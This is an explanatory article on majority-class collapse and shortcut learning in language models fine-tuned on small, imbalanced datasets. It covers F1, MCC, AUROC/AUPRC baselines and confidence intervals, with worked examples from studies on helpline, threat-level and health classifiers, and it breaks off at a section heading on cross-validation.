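# Shortcut learning and majority-class collapse in models fine-tuned on small, imbalanced datasets

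## Two ways a fine-tuned classifier can score well without learning its task

Majority-class collapse and shortcut learning are two failures of machine-learning classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier might sort helpline calls into "high risk" and "not high risk", or X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". In majority-class collapse, the trained model predicts the most common class for nearly every input. In shortcut learning, the model relies on an incidental feature that went with the label in the collected data. Either way, the model can score well on a test without having learned the target signal, the information in the input that the labels should teach it to use. The risk is greatest when someone adapts a large general-purpose model to a narrow task with a few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples, most of them from one class.

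### From a pre-trained model to a classifier

Three hundred labelled examples are too few to train a large language model from scratch, so researchers usually start from a model that has already been pre-trained, meaning trained at length on text without human labels. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) established a widely copied way of doing this in *BERT*. They selected 15% of the word pieces in a corpus of about 3.3 billion words, hid most of them, and trained a network to recover the originals from the text on either side. The resulting network's internal activations carry a good deal of information about language, but it has not yet been trained to answer a particular question such as "is this caller at high risk?"

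Fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on labelled examples. For classification, Devlin and colleagues took the vector that the network computes at a special position at the start of the text and multiplied it by a small new weight matrix, the classification head, with one row per class. This gives one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. In the smaller of their two models, the vector has 768 entries, so a two-class head adds 1,536 weights to the existing 110 million or so. They then trained all the weights together.

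Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its average cross-entropy loss over all examples. The loss for a single example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct class. A model that gives the correct class 90% has a loss of 0.11, one that gives it 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 10% has a loss of 2.30. The loss doesn't depend on how the model arrived at its probabilities, so a model can lower its average loss without learning the task, either by giving the more common class a higher probability or by using an incidental cue that correlates with the correct class.

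Updating every weight becomes expensive when a model has billions of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes each pre-trained weight matrix *W*₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. A layer that used to compute *W*₀*x* from its input *x* now computes

*h* = *W*₀*x* + *BAx*

and only *A* and *B* change during training. (In practice a constant also scales the added term.) If *W*₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r*, the rank, is a small number such as 8 or 16. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, this means training 131,072 numbers in place of 16.8 million. *B* starts at zero, so at the first step the adapted model behaves exactly like the pre-trained one.

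Developers often fine-tune large language models as classifiers without adding a new head. They put the question in the prompt, train the model to reply with the label as a word, and apply the cross-entropy loss only to that reply. Most of the recent cases of collapse described below come from models tuned in this way with LoRA. The evidence on whether LoRA makes collapse more or less likely than full fine-tuning is indirect. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets for instruction following and reasoning, but those datasets are very different from a few hundred imbalanced labels. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure, so equal scores on one kind of task do not guarantee equal behaviour on another.

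### Class imbalance and the confusion matrix

Labelled data are rarely divided evenly among classes. Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination*, collected cyber threat reports that security experts had rated by severity. Their training set held 774 reports marked Low, 251 marked Medium and 111 marked High, so the imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest, is about 7. A program that always outputs Low without reading the report is right on 68.3% of their test set. This is the majority-class baseline, the score of a classifier that always predicts the most common class. *Female YouTube Content Creators in Bangladesh* (2026) gives a similar figure for viewers' comments in its health and fitness category, where labelling every comment positive would be 71% accurate.

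To see what lies behind an accuracy figure one needs the confusion matrix, a table that counts the test cases by true class and predicted class. Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, fine-tuned language models on call transcripts from Lebanon's suicide-prevention lifeline. One of their tasks was to pick out high-risk calls, and the test set for it held 60 calls, of which 18 were high risk. Their best model on the Arabic text produced these counts:

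| | Model answered "high risk" | Model answered "not high risk" |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk calls (18) | 12 true positives | 6 false negatives |
| Other calls (42) | 3 false positives | 39 true negatives |

Accuracy is 51 out of 60, or 85%. Recall is the share of real positives that the model finds, here 12 of 18, or 67%. Precision is the share of the model's positive answers that are correct, here 12 of 15, or 80%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.73. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a model cannot get a high F1 on a rare class by labeling every case positive, or by labeling only one obvious case positive. The same calculation for the negative class gives 0.90. The macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these two per-class F1 scores, here 0.81.

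### Collapse: a model that ignores its input

The helpline study also includes a clear case of majority-class collapse. A smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for three passes over 237 calls, 30% of them high risk, and then predicted "no" for all 60 test calls. Its accuracy was 70%, but its recall on high-risk calls was zero and its macro-F1 was 0.41. A version trained for ten passes found 5 of the 18 high-risk calls, which is still poor, but it no longer predicted "no" every time.

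A model can collapse to one answer even without severe imbalance. On a second task in the same study, with 52% of calls positive, three models answered "yes" for all or nearly all callers. This failure is easier to notice than collapse on the skewed task, because 52% accuracy on a yes-or-no question is close to chance, while 70% looks like partial success. Fine-tuning is also not always the cause. The 70-billion-parameter model behind the confusion matrix above had already answered "no" to all 60 calls before Ma and colleagues fine-tuned it. Checking a model's answers from before fine-tuning therefore helps establish whether training produced the collapse.

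Collapse can also be partial. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on their full, skewed training set, the models predicted Low for over 90% of test reports. *HealthSLM-Bench* (2025) found a milder collapse when it compared small language models fine-tuned on health-monitoring data before and after rebalancing. The predictions of the models trained on the original data clustered on the dominant labels.

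*An Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Transformer Framework for Health Misinformation Verification* (Bukar, Abduljalil and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment on health rumours in Nigeria, with 42 training claims each marked true, false or misleading. After the researchers added paraphrases of the rarer classes and weighted the loss, one of their models put all 14 test claims in a single class. Adding background passages about the diseases left its confusion matrix exactly the same. This is what one would expect if the model's output no longer depended on its input, but the result is only an illustration because the passages were generic and the test set was tiny.

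### Shortcuts: a model that uses the wrong part of its input

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the standard account of shortcut learning, defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as real-world use. "Shortcut" can also mean the feature such a rule relies on, which predicts the label in the collected data but not where people will use the model. This second sense is more useful for someone inspecting a dataset. For example, if most photographs of cows show them in a pasture, a network can label cows correctly by detecting grass, but it will then miss a cow on a beach.

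Geirhos and colleagues illustrated shortcut learning with a toy example, in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned location instead of shape. Both predicted the label perfectly in the training pictures, so training did not favor shape over location.

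Shortcut learning differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training examples. An overfitted rule fails on a random held-out portion of the same data, whereas a shortcut still works there because the held-out portion contains the same coincidental correlation.

A collapsed model ignores its input, while a shortcut model uses the wrong part of it, and one model can do both. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that worked well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital system a scan came from, for instance from a metal token in the image, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at that hospital. A model that relied only on this information would give every patient at a given hospital the same answer, so it would have collapsed within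 each hospital while using a shortcut to distinguish between hospitals.

### A worked example with 100 cases

Suppose a test set holds 100 cases, of which 10 are positive. An incidental cue, such as a phrase that one clinic puts in its notes, appears in 8 of the positives and 3 of the negatives. The table compares a model that always answers "negative" with one that answers "positive" exactly when the cue is present. It also shows the cue model's results on 100 new cases, again with 10 positives, where the cue appears in half of each class.

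| Rule | Positives found (of 10) | False alarms (of 90) | Accuracy | F1 on positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always negative | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Cue alone, original data | 8 | 3 | 95% | 0.76 |
| Cue alone, after the shift | 5 | 45 | 50% | 0.17 |

A model that always predicts the majority class has respectable accuracy, but its F1 of zero on the positives makes the failure easy to detect. The cue model is harder to catch. It beats the majority-class baseline by five points, with a precision of 73% and a recall of 80%, and a model that had learned the target signal but made five errors could get the same scores. The cue model also predicts the majority class whenever the cue is absent, as it is in 89 of the original 100 cases, including the two positives that the model misses.

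After the shift, the cue model flags 50 people, 5 of them correctly. Its 10% precision is no better than flagging people at random, because 10% of the cases are positive. The constant rule would still be 90% accurate, so ranking the two models by accuracy would now favor the constant rule, even though it detects no positive cases.

Per-class scores therefore reveal collapse on the original test set, but they reveal a shortcut only when the test data includes examples where the cue doesn't match the label. Shortcuts can produce high per-class scores on real data as well. In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained a depression classifier on only the interviewer's side of clinical interviews, and it reached an F1 of 0.80 on depressed participants and 0.89 on the others.

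### Telling the cases apart

A failed run, in which optimisation breaks down and the model ends no better than the majority-class baseline, can look just like collapse. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, found that training loss stayed nearly constant in such runs, while runs that differed only in the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) learned the task. The table shows the typical pattern for each condition. Real models can fall between these patterns, and if a model has a weak shortcut, its score may drop only modestly when the data shift.

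| Condition | Accuracy on the original test set | Per-class F1 | Rerun with other seeds | Test data in which the cue no longer goes with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed run | At or below the majority-class baseline | Usually zero on the rare class | Some seeds succeed | Little change, as there was no skill to lose |
| Collapsed model | Close to the baseline | Zero or near zero on the rare class | Usually the same result | Little change if the class proportions stay the same |
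| Shortcut model | Often above the baseline | Can be good on every class | Usually similar scores | Sharp drop |
| Model that has learned the target signal | Above the baseline | Good on every class | Usually similar scores | Scores largely hold |

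## Setting the baselines and reading per-class F1

The majority-class baseline is usually quoted for accuracy, but papers on imbalanced data tend to report several metrics, each with its own baseline. Anyone can calculate these baselines from the class counts before training a model.

### What an always-majority classifier scores

A classifier that always predicts the most common class has an accuracy of *p*, the share of test cases in that class. Its recall is 1 for that class and 0 for every other class, so its balanced accuracy, the unweighted average of the per-class recalls, is 1/*K* on a test set with *K* classes.

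The F1 score takes one more step. A share *p* of the predictions is right, so the common class has precision *p* and recall 1, and their harmonic mean is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). For the other classes precision is zero divided by zero. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, follow the usual convention and set the score to zero in such cases. Averaging over all *K* classes gives

macro-F1 = 2*p* / (*K*(1 + *p*))

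Another common metric is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures the correlation between predicted and true labels on a scale from −1 to 1. With two classes, and the usual abbreviations for true and false positives and negatives, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A classifier that never predicts "positive" has TP = FP = 0, which makes both the numerator and the denominator of the Matthews correlation coefficient zero. The coefficient is then undefined, and software reports it as 0 by convention.

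| Metric | Always-majority score | Two classes, 90% in one | Three classes, 68.3% in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *p* | 0.900 | 0.683 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1/*K* | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| Macro-F1 | 2*p*/(*K*(1 + *p*)) | 0.474 | 0.271 |
| F1 weighted by class size | 2*p*²/(1 + *p*) | 0.853 | 0.555 |
| MCC | 0 by convention | 0 | 0 |

For two classes and *p* = 0.7, the formula gives a macro-F1 of 0.41, the score Ma and colleagues reported for the helpline model that answered "no" to all 60 calls.

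Random guessing can set a slightly higher macro-F1 baseline than always predicting the majority class. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that the expected macro-F1 of a chance classifier is at most 1/*K* for *K* classes, and that random guessing reaches this value if it picks each class as often as the class occurs. In the three-class example, such guessing would get a macro-F1 of about 0.33, against 0.27 for the constant answer, although its accuracy would be only about 52%. A model can therefore beat the majority-class baseline on macro-F1 and still do no better than random guessing.

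### Which F1 a paper reports

Several different quantities are called F1. In a two-class task, "the F1 score" usually means the F1 of whichever class the researchers call positive. If that is the common class, the always-majority classifier scores 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which is 0.95 when *p* is 0.9. Even on an evenly split test set, answering "yes" every time scores 0.67. On the helpline study's second task, where 52% of calls were positive, a model that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.68, which a reader could easily mistake for moderate success. Treating the rare class as positive removes most of the problem, but the baseline is still not quite zero, since calling every case positive gives an F1 of 0.18 when 10% of cases are positive.

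With more than two classes, researchers have to combine the per-class scores. Micro-F1 pools the counts from all classes before computing precision and recall. When each case has exactly one label, every wrong answer is a false positive for the predicted class and a false negative for the correct class. The pooled error counts are therefore equal, and micro-F1 equals accuracy. Weighted F1 averages the per-class scores in proportion to class size, so the common class dominates again. Opitz adds that an extra mistake can sometimes raise weighted F1, and finds no clear reason to prefer it to accuracy.

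Macro-F1 gives each class equal weight, but two formulas share the name. The one used here computes F1 for each class and averages the results. The other averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The formulas agree for a classifier that always predicts the same class. They diverge once the model begins to make a few predictions of the rare class, which is when someone checking for collapse most needs a reliable number. Suppose 10 of 100 cases are positive and a model flags just one case, correctly. The first formula gives 0.57, up from 0.47 when the model flags no cases, while the second gives 0.70.

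Macro-F1 can be calculated by averaging the per-class F1 scores, or by taking the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. Opitz and Burst proved that the second formula never gives the lower value, and that the gap can approach 0.5. In one of their examples, a classifier gets 10,000 of 10,200 cases wrong, and its macro-F1 is 0.02 by the first formula and 0.50 by the second. The choice of formula can also reverse the ranking of two models. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the F1 scores, because the other formula gives higher scores to models whose errors lean heavily towards one class.

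Papers often don't specify which formula they used. Opitz examined 42 overview papers from SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, and found that fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their metric. One team in the 2023 competition reported that it had trained and validated its system without knowing that the organisers computed macro-F1 with the other formula.

Even under the better formula, a model can score well while failing on one class. Zhang and Li (2026), in *RA-FinBERT*, fine-tuned a financial language model on 429 news items to label them positive, neutral or negative. On 93 test items, the text-only version had an accuracy of 0.634 and a macro-F1 of 0.526, well above the majority-class baselines of 0.484 and 0.217. Its F1 on the neutral class was only 0.20, because it found 2 of the 11 neutral items and wrongly labeled 7 others neutral.

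Adding four numerical features raised the count to 5 of 11, but this is weak evidence that the model got better at reading the text. Three of the features came from VADER, a rule-based sentiment tool, and the labels were made by applying thresholds to another VADER score.

The class with the lowest F1 is not always the rarest. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight LLM Framework for Disaster Humanitarian Information Classification*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 53,531 tweets about disasters, with an imbalance ratio of about 59. Tweets about missing or found people were the rarest, yet the model's F1 on them was 0.80. Its lowest F1, 0.60, was on "other relevant information", the second most common category. GPT-4 also did badly on the pairs of categories that the fine-tuned model confused most, which suggests that the labels overlap in meaning, a problem that more examples of a rare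 class would not fix.

The same study shows how much one small class can move a macro average. Increasing the LoRA rank from 32 to 64 raised accuracy from 79.5% to 79.6% but lowered macro-F1 from 0.781 to 0.778. F1 on the missing or found people class, which probably had only about 70 test tweets, fell by more than four points.

### The threat-level study

The cyber threat study by Wang and colleagues illustrates these baselines. They collected 2,005 events from public threat-intelligence feeds in August 2025. After discarding events that were unrated or too long for the models, they had 1,136 for training and 486 for testing. Of the training events, 68% were labelled Low. The test set had 332 Low, 107 Medium and 47 High events.

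Before fine-tuning, none of the ten models came near the majority-class baseline's accuracy of 0.683, because they tended to overestimate the danger and answer Medium or High. Only Command-R+ (0.313) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.277) beat the baseline's macro-F1 of 0.271, and neither reached the 0.333 expected from guessing randomly in proportion to the class frequencies.

Fine-tuning on all 1,136 events produced the opposite error, the partial collapse described earlier, in which over 90% of predictions were Low. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting accuracy as deceptively high and the macro-F1 as poor. They then cut the training data to 111 events per level, the number of High events available, which discarded about 70% of the training set. They also tried two input formats, JSON, which is full of braces and quotation marks, and a plainer text layout with headings. All the fine-tuned scores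 below come from the balanced training set.

| Model | Accuracy, text | Macro-F1, text | Accuracy, JSON | Macro-F1, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Low | 0.683 | 0.271 | 0.683 | 0.271 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.704 | 0.574 | 0.669 | 0.546 |
| Command-R+ | 0.698 | 0.554 | 0.689 | 0.517 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.675 | 0.520 | 0.640 | 0.480 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.669 | 0.501 | 0.846 | 0.305 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.504 | 0.409 | 0.741 | 0.284 |

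Accuracy near the baseline doesn't show whether a model has learned anything. On text input, the best model beat the constant answer by only two points of accuracy, or about 10 events out of 486. But its macro-F1 was more than double the baseline, which is impossible without many correct answers on Medium and High events. Errors on Low events nearly cancelled out those gains in accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B fell slightly below the baseline on accuracy and still had a macro-F1 of 0.520.

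It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from balancing, because Wang and colleagues gave no scores for the models trained on the full data and said only that these models tended to answer Low. Their best macro-F1 is still modest, and they consider the models unfit for practical deployment.

### Spotting collapse from two published numbers

On JSON input, Gemma-3-12B has by far the highest accuracy in the table, yet its macro-F1 is barely above the baseline. The always-majority formula suggests that both Gemma models always predict the majority class here. With three classes, Gemma-3-12B's accuracy of 0.846 gives a macro-F1 of between 0.305 and 0.306, and the published figure is 0.305. Gemma-3-1B's accuracy of 0.741 gives 0.284, exactly as published.

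This match is informative because the formula also gives the lowest macro-F1 possible at a given accuracy. A class's F1 equals 2*c*/(2*c* + *e*), where *c* is the number of correct predictions of that class and *e* is the number of errors that involve it. Since *e* cannot exceed the total number of errors, replacing it with that total cannot raise F1. Each extra correct answer in a class then adds less to its F1 than the one before, so the sum over classes is smallest when all the correct answers fall in one class. The lowest possible macro-F1 at an accuracy of *a* is therefore 2*a*/(*K*(1 + *a*)), and a model at this minimum has all its correct answers in a single class.

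A model that always answers Low cannot score 0.846 on the full test set, though, because only 68.3% of the 486 events are Low. To reach that accuracy, a model would need 411 correct answers, at least 79 of them on Medium or High events, and its macro-F1 would then be above 0.5. The published accuracy and macro-F1 therefore cannot both come from the full test set. An always-Low model would get both scores on a subset of at most 392 events, 84.6% of them Low. The scoring may have excluded replies that failed to parse as valid labels. Han and colleagues scored their models this way, reporting metrics only for valid outputs.

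This conclusion rests only on arithmetic from the scores Wang and colleagues published, and they do not draw it themselves. Gemma-3-1B's accuracy of 0.005 on JSON input before fine-tuning counts against it. Even always answering High would have scored 0.097, so invalid replies probably counted as errors in that run. The scoring may have changed between runs, or the table may contain a mistake. It is also unclear why invalid replies would occur mostly on Medium and High events.

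If the two models did collapse, the class frequencies in their fine-tuning data cannot have been the direct cause, because that data was balanced. The same two models did not collapse on text input with the same number of events per class.

### Balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation

Balanced accuracy is the chance that the model correctly labels a case picked at random from a randomly chosen class. It does not change when a class becomes rarer, provided the model's recall on each class stays the same. For the helpline model whose confusion matrix appeared earlier, it is 0.80.

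This stability becomes a weakness when positives are very rare. Suppose a screening test detects 90% of patients with a disease and clears 95% of people without it, for a balanced accuracy of 0.925. Among 10,000 people of whom 100 are ill, it detects 90 and raises 495 false alarms, so only 15% of its alarms are correct. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which covers software for detecting early oesophageal cancer, warns for this reason that balanced accuracy can overstate clinical usefulness.

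The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells of the confusion matrix and responds to class proportions. For the helpline model it is 0.63. Chicco and Jurman argued in 2020 that every scientific field should prefer it to accuracy and F1. Opitz is less convinced, because an additional error can sometimes raise the coefficient and because its denominator depends on how unevenly the model spreads its predictions. Its scale is also hard to relate to practical consequences. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) evaluates a classifier with 60% recall on each class on two small datasets. Its MCC was 0.20 with 10 positives and 10 negatives, and 0.17 with 5 positives and 15 negatives. Precision fell from 60% to 33%, which lets a user see much more directly what has changed.

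### The dispute over AUROC and precision-recall curves

The metrics so far use only a model's final answers. If the model also gives each case a score, such as the probability of the label word, one can also measure how well it ranks the cases. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on the positives against the false-positive rate, the share of negatives that the model labels positive, at every score threshold. The area under it, AUROC, equals the chance that a random positive has a higher score than a random negative. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and its area is AUPRC, which software often computes as "average precision". A model with no ranking ability has an AUROC of 0.5 and an AUPRC equal to the share of positives.

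Unlike F1, AUROC can show whether a model that predicts "negative" every time still scores positive examples above most negative ones. If it does, AUROC will be well above 0.5, and moving the threshold may recover useful predictions. If the model has stopped responding to its input, AUROC will be about 0.5.

Many researchers believe AUPRC is a better metric than AUROC whenever positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier made an influential case for precision-recall plots. In their simulations, ROC curves looked the same with 1,000 negatives as with 10,000. At one threshold, a model found 500 of 1,000 positives in both cases, but with the larger set of negatives its false positives rose from 160 to 1,600 and its precision fell from about 75% to 25%. They also tested five programs that find one type of gene, using data with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.89, which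 seems good, but AUPRC ranged from 0.015 to 0.106. The program with the best AUROC came second on AUPRC.

In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated classifiers of fixed skill while changing the share of positives from 50% to 1%. AUROC stayed constant and AUPRC fell sharply. In their view, imbalance does not inflate AUROC, because AUROC measures only how well the model ranks examples, while AUPRC also depends on the class proportions. Subtracting the random baseline from AUPRC, or dividing by it, did not remove this dependence, so AUPRC values from datasets with different class proportions are not comparable.

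Their argument holds only if the added negatives are as hard as the existing ones. When Richardson and colleagues added only easy negatives, AUROC rose towards 1 and AUPRC did not change. A high AUROC may therefore mean only that the common class is full of obviously irrelevant cases.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found the exact difference between the two areas. Let *π* be the share of positives, and let *t* be the score of a randomly chosen positive. Then

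AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(*t*)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *π*) × E[FPR(*t*) / P(score > *t*)]

Here FPR(*t*) is the share of negatives that score above *t*, P(score > *t*) is the share of all cases that do, and E is the average over positives. AUPRC divides by P(score > *t*), which is small near the top of the ranking, so false positives there lower AUPRC more than those further down.

For example, suppose a model ranks ten cases and the two positives are in second and fifth place. AUROC is 0.75 and average precision is 0.45. Moving either positive up one place raises AUROC to 0.81, but average precision rises to 0.70 if the upper one moves and only to 0.50 if the lower one does.

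The choice should therefore depend on which mistakes matter, not on class imbalance alone. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC where missing a positive is the more serious error, as in early cancer screening, because the missed cases are those with low scores. They recommend AUPRC where false positives are the main concern and people act only on the highest-scoring cases, as when chemists choose a few molecules to test. They also proved that, under certain conditions, AUPRC favors improvements in groups where positives are common. In their simulation with positive rates of 5% and 1%, selecting models by AUPRC helped the first group far more than the second. Their tests on real datasets gave mixed results where the groups had similar rates and showed a clearer effect where the rates differed more.

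The older rule is still widespread. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that stated it, 167 of them without a citation, and *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still calls AUROC potentially deceptive under severe imbalance. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), on detecting a rare heart condition, gives a better reason for selecting models by average precision, which is that a screening tool acts on the cases ranked highest. It also reports AUROC. Saito and Rehmsmeier's practical warning still holds too, because a user who must check every alarm needs to know how many will be false.

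### Which numbers to report

The confusion matrix, with the number of test cases in each class, is the most useful result to publish because readers can use it to compute accuracy, every per-class score, both versions of macro-F1 and the Matthews correlation. The results table should also include rows for the always-majority classifier and the same model before fine-tuning. If the model writes its answers as text, the authors should also state how many replies were invalid and whether those counted as errors, which would have settled the question about the Gemma results.

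Precision, recall and F1 for each class belong in the main results, along with macro-F1 and its formula. For a class with very few test cases, counts such as "2 of 11" are clearer than percentages, and a confidence interval shows how uncertain the result is. If the model produces scores, AUROC and AUPRC are both worth reporting, with the share of positives next to AUPRC.

Per-class recall is particularly useful to someone whose data have different class proportions, because it lets them estimate the precision they would get. The helpline model's precision of 80% came from a test set where 30% of calls were high risk. If only 5% of calls were high risk, and the model still found 67% of them and wrongly flagged 7% of the others, its precision would be about 33%.

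## Judging scores that rest on few minority examples

A test set of several hundred cases may hold only a dozen from the rare class, and the model's recall on that class is calculated from those dozen alone. A model that finds 10 of the 12 has a recall of 0.83, but a model that finds only 60% of such cases in the long run has an 8% chance of doing at least this well.

### An interval for recall or precision

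A 95% confidence interval gives a range of long-run values that are compatible with the observed count. For a proportion *p̂* measured on *n* cases, the Wilson interval is

( *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96. For 10 of 12, the centre is 0.75 and the half-width 0.20, so the interval runs from 0.55 to 0.95. The centre lies below 0.83 because the formula pulls small samples towards one half, much as if someone had added two successes and two failures to the data.

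Many papers use the simpler Wald interval, *p̂* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), which here runs from 0.62 to an impossible 1.04. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated a classifier with a true recall of 0.95 and 20 positive test cases, and found that the Wald interval contained the true value only 66% of the time. The Wilson interval did much better across the simulations, containing the true value 89% of the time in its worst case, which had 11 cases.

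*n* is the number of true members of the class for recall and the number of cases the model assigned to the class for precision, not the total size of the test set.

| Result | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 12 rare cases found | 0.83 | 0.55 to 0.95 |
| 100 of 120 rare cases found | 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.89 |
| Helpline model, recall (12 of 18) | 0.67 | 0.44 to 0.84 |
| Helpline model, precision (12 of 15) | 0.80 | 0.55 to 0.93 |
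| Collapsed helpline model, recall (0 of 18) | 0 | 0 to 0.18 |

The test results are consistent with even the model that answered "no" to all 60 test calls finding up to 18% of high-risk calls in the long run. Anglin calculates that estimating a recall of 0.8 to within 0.1 either way takes about 60 positive cases, and estimating it to within 0.05 takes about 245. If 10% of cases are positive, that means labelling roughly 600 or 2,450 test cases.

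### Bootstrapping an interval for macro-F1

F1 is not a simple proportion, so the Wilson formula does not apply to it. The usual substitute is the bootstrap, which needs no retraining:

1. From a test set of *N* cases, draw *N* at random with replacement, keeping each case's true label and prediction together.
2. Compute the F1 of every class on the drawn cases and average them.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

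Without correction, this interval is too narrow when positives are scarce. In Anglin's simulations with 10% positives and 30 to 100 test cases, its coverage of the true F1 rarely reached 90%. Adding one imaginary case to each cell of the confusion matrix before drawing raised coverage to about 95% in nearly all conditions. The enlarged matrix can also be used to compute macro-F1, but Anglin tested the correction on the F1 of the positive class, not on macro-F1.

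Properly calculated uncertainty intervals are wide when the test set is small. *Decoupling Parcellation from Classification* (2026) classified brain scans from 21 people with Alzheimer's disease and 60 without, and its intervals for F1 had a median width of 0.23. In *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?*, Kang, Chou and colleagues (2026) tested their best system on 45 interviews, 14 of them with depressed participants. The system's macro-F1 was 0.669, with an interval from 0.509 to 0.806. The lower end is barely above 0.5, which random guessing can reach on two classes.

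### Comparing two models on the same cases

Two models tested on the same cases face the same easy and hard examples, so one can be better even if their intervals overlap. A paired bootstrap accounts for this by scoring both models on the same randomly drawn cases and recording the difference in each draw. *AnnoCaseLaw* (2025), a benchmark for annotating legal opinions, uses the same drawn cases for the models it compares. If the 95% interval for the difference includes zero, the test set does not show which model is better.

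McNemar's exact test compares two models using only the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models were equally good, each such case would be equally likely to favor either one. Suppose one model finds 10 of the 12 rare cases and another finds 7, all among those 10. They differ on three cases, and the chance that all three would favor the same model is 2 × (1/2)³, or 0.25. The rise in recall from 0.58 to 0.83 is therefore weak evidence of improvement. Even when every differing case favors the same model, five cases give a p-value of 0.06, and at least six are needed to get below the customary 0.05.

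When Kang and colleagues added a text model to one based on the timing of the conversation, test macro-F1 rose from 0.631 to 0.669, but only 2 of the 45 decisions changed. Their paired intervals all included or touched zero, and they describe the ranking of their systems as indicative.

### Variation from seeds and data splits

All these intervals are for a single trained model, but retraining it with another random seed or on another sample of the data also changes the score. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, measured these effects separately for BERT fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled examples. They varied one factor ten times while holding the others fixed, repeated this for 100 settings of the other factors, and averaged the resulting standard deviations. The table gives these averages in points of macro-F1 for four of their datasets.

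| What varied | Paraphrase pairs (MRPC) | Grammaticality (CoLA) | News topics (AG News) | Question types (TREC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which examples had labels | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Division into training, validation and test data | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Initial weights | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Order of training examples | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Everything at once | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

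A random seed usually sets the initial weights and the order of examples. On the two-class tasks (the first two columns), both mattered almost as much as the choice of data, while on the other tasks the choice of data mattered more. Pecher and colleagues scored each run on 1,000 test cases, so the split probably has a larger effect with a test set of 60.

Newer studies show that the relative effects of retraining and of changing the held-out examples can vary widely. In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026), where each domain had only 5 to 10 problems, retraining moved the score by 1.5 points and changing the held-out problems moved it by 11. But the seed can also have the larger effect. *Persuasion Index* (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with ten seeds on fixed splits. On one dataset, recall on the positive class averaged 0.44 with a standard deviation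 of 0.26, and one run never correctly identified a positive case. A spread this large suggests that some runs failed outright, so the training itself needs to be diagnosed. Scores for large models can also depend on the seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), two LoRA runs on a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in seed scored 76.2 and 68.7.

### Stratified and repeated cross-validation

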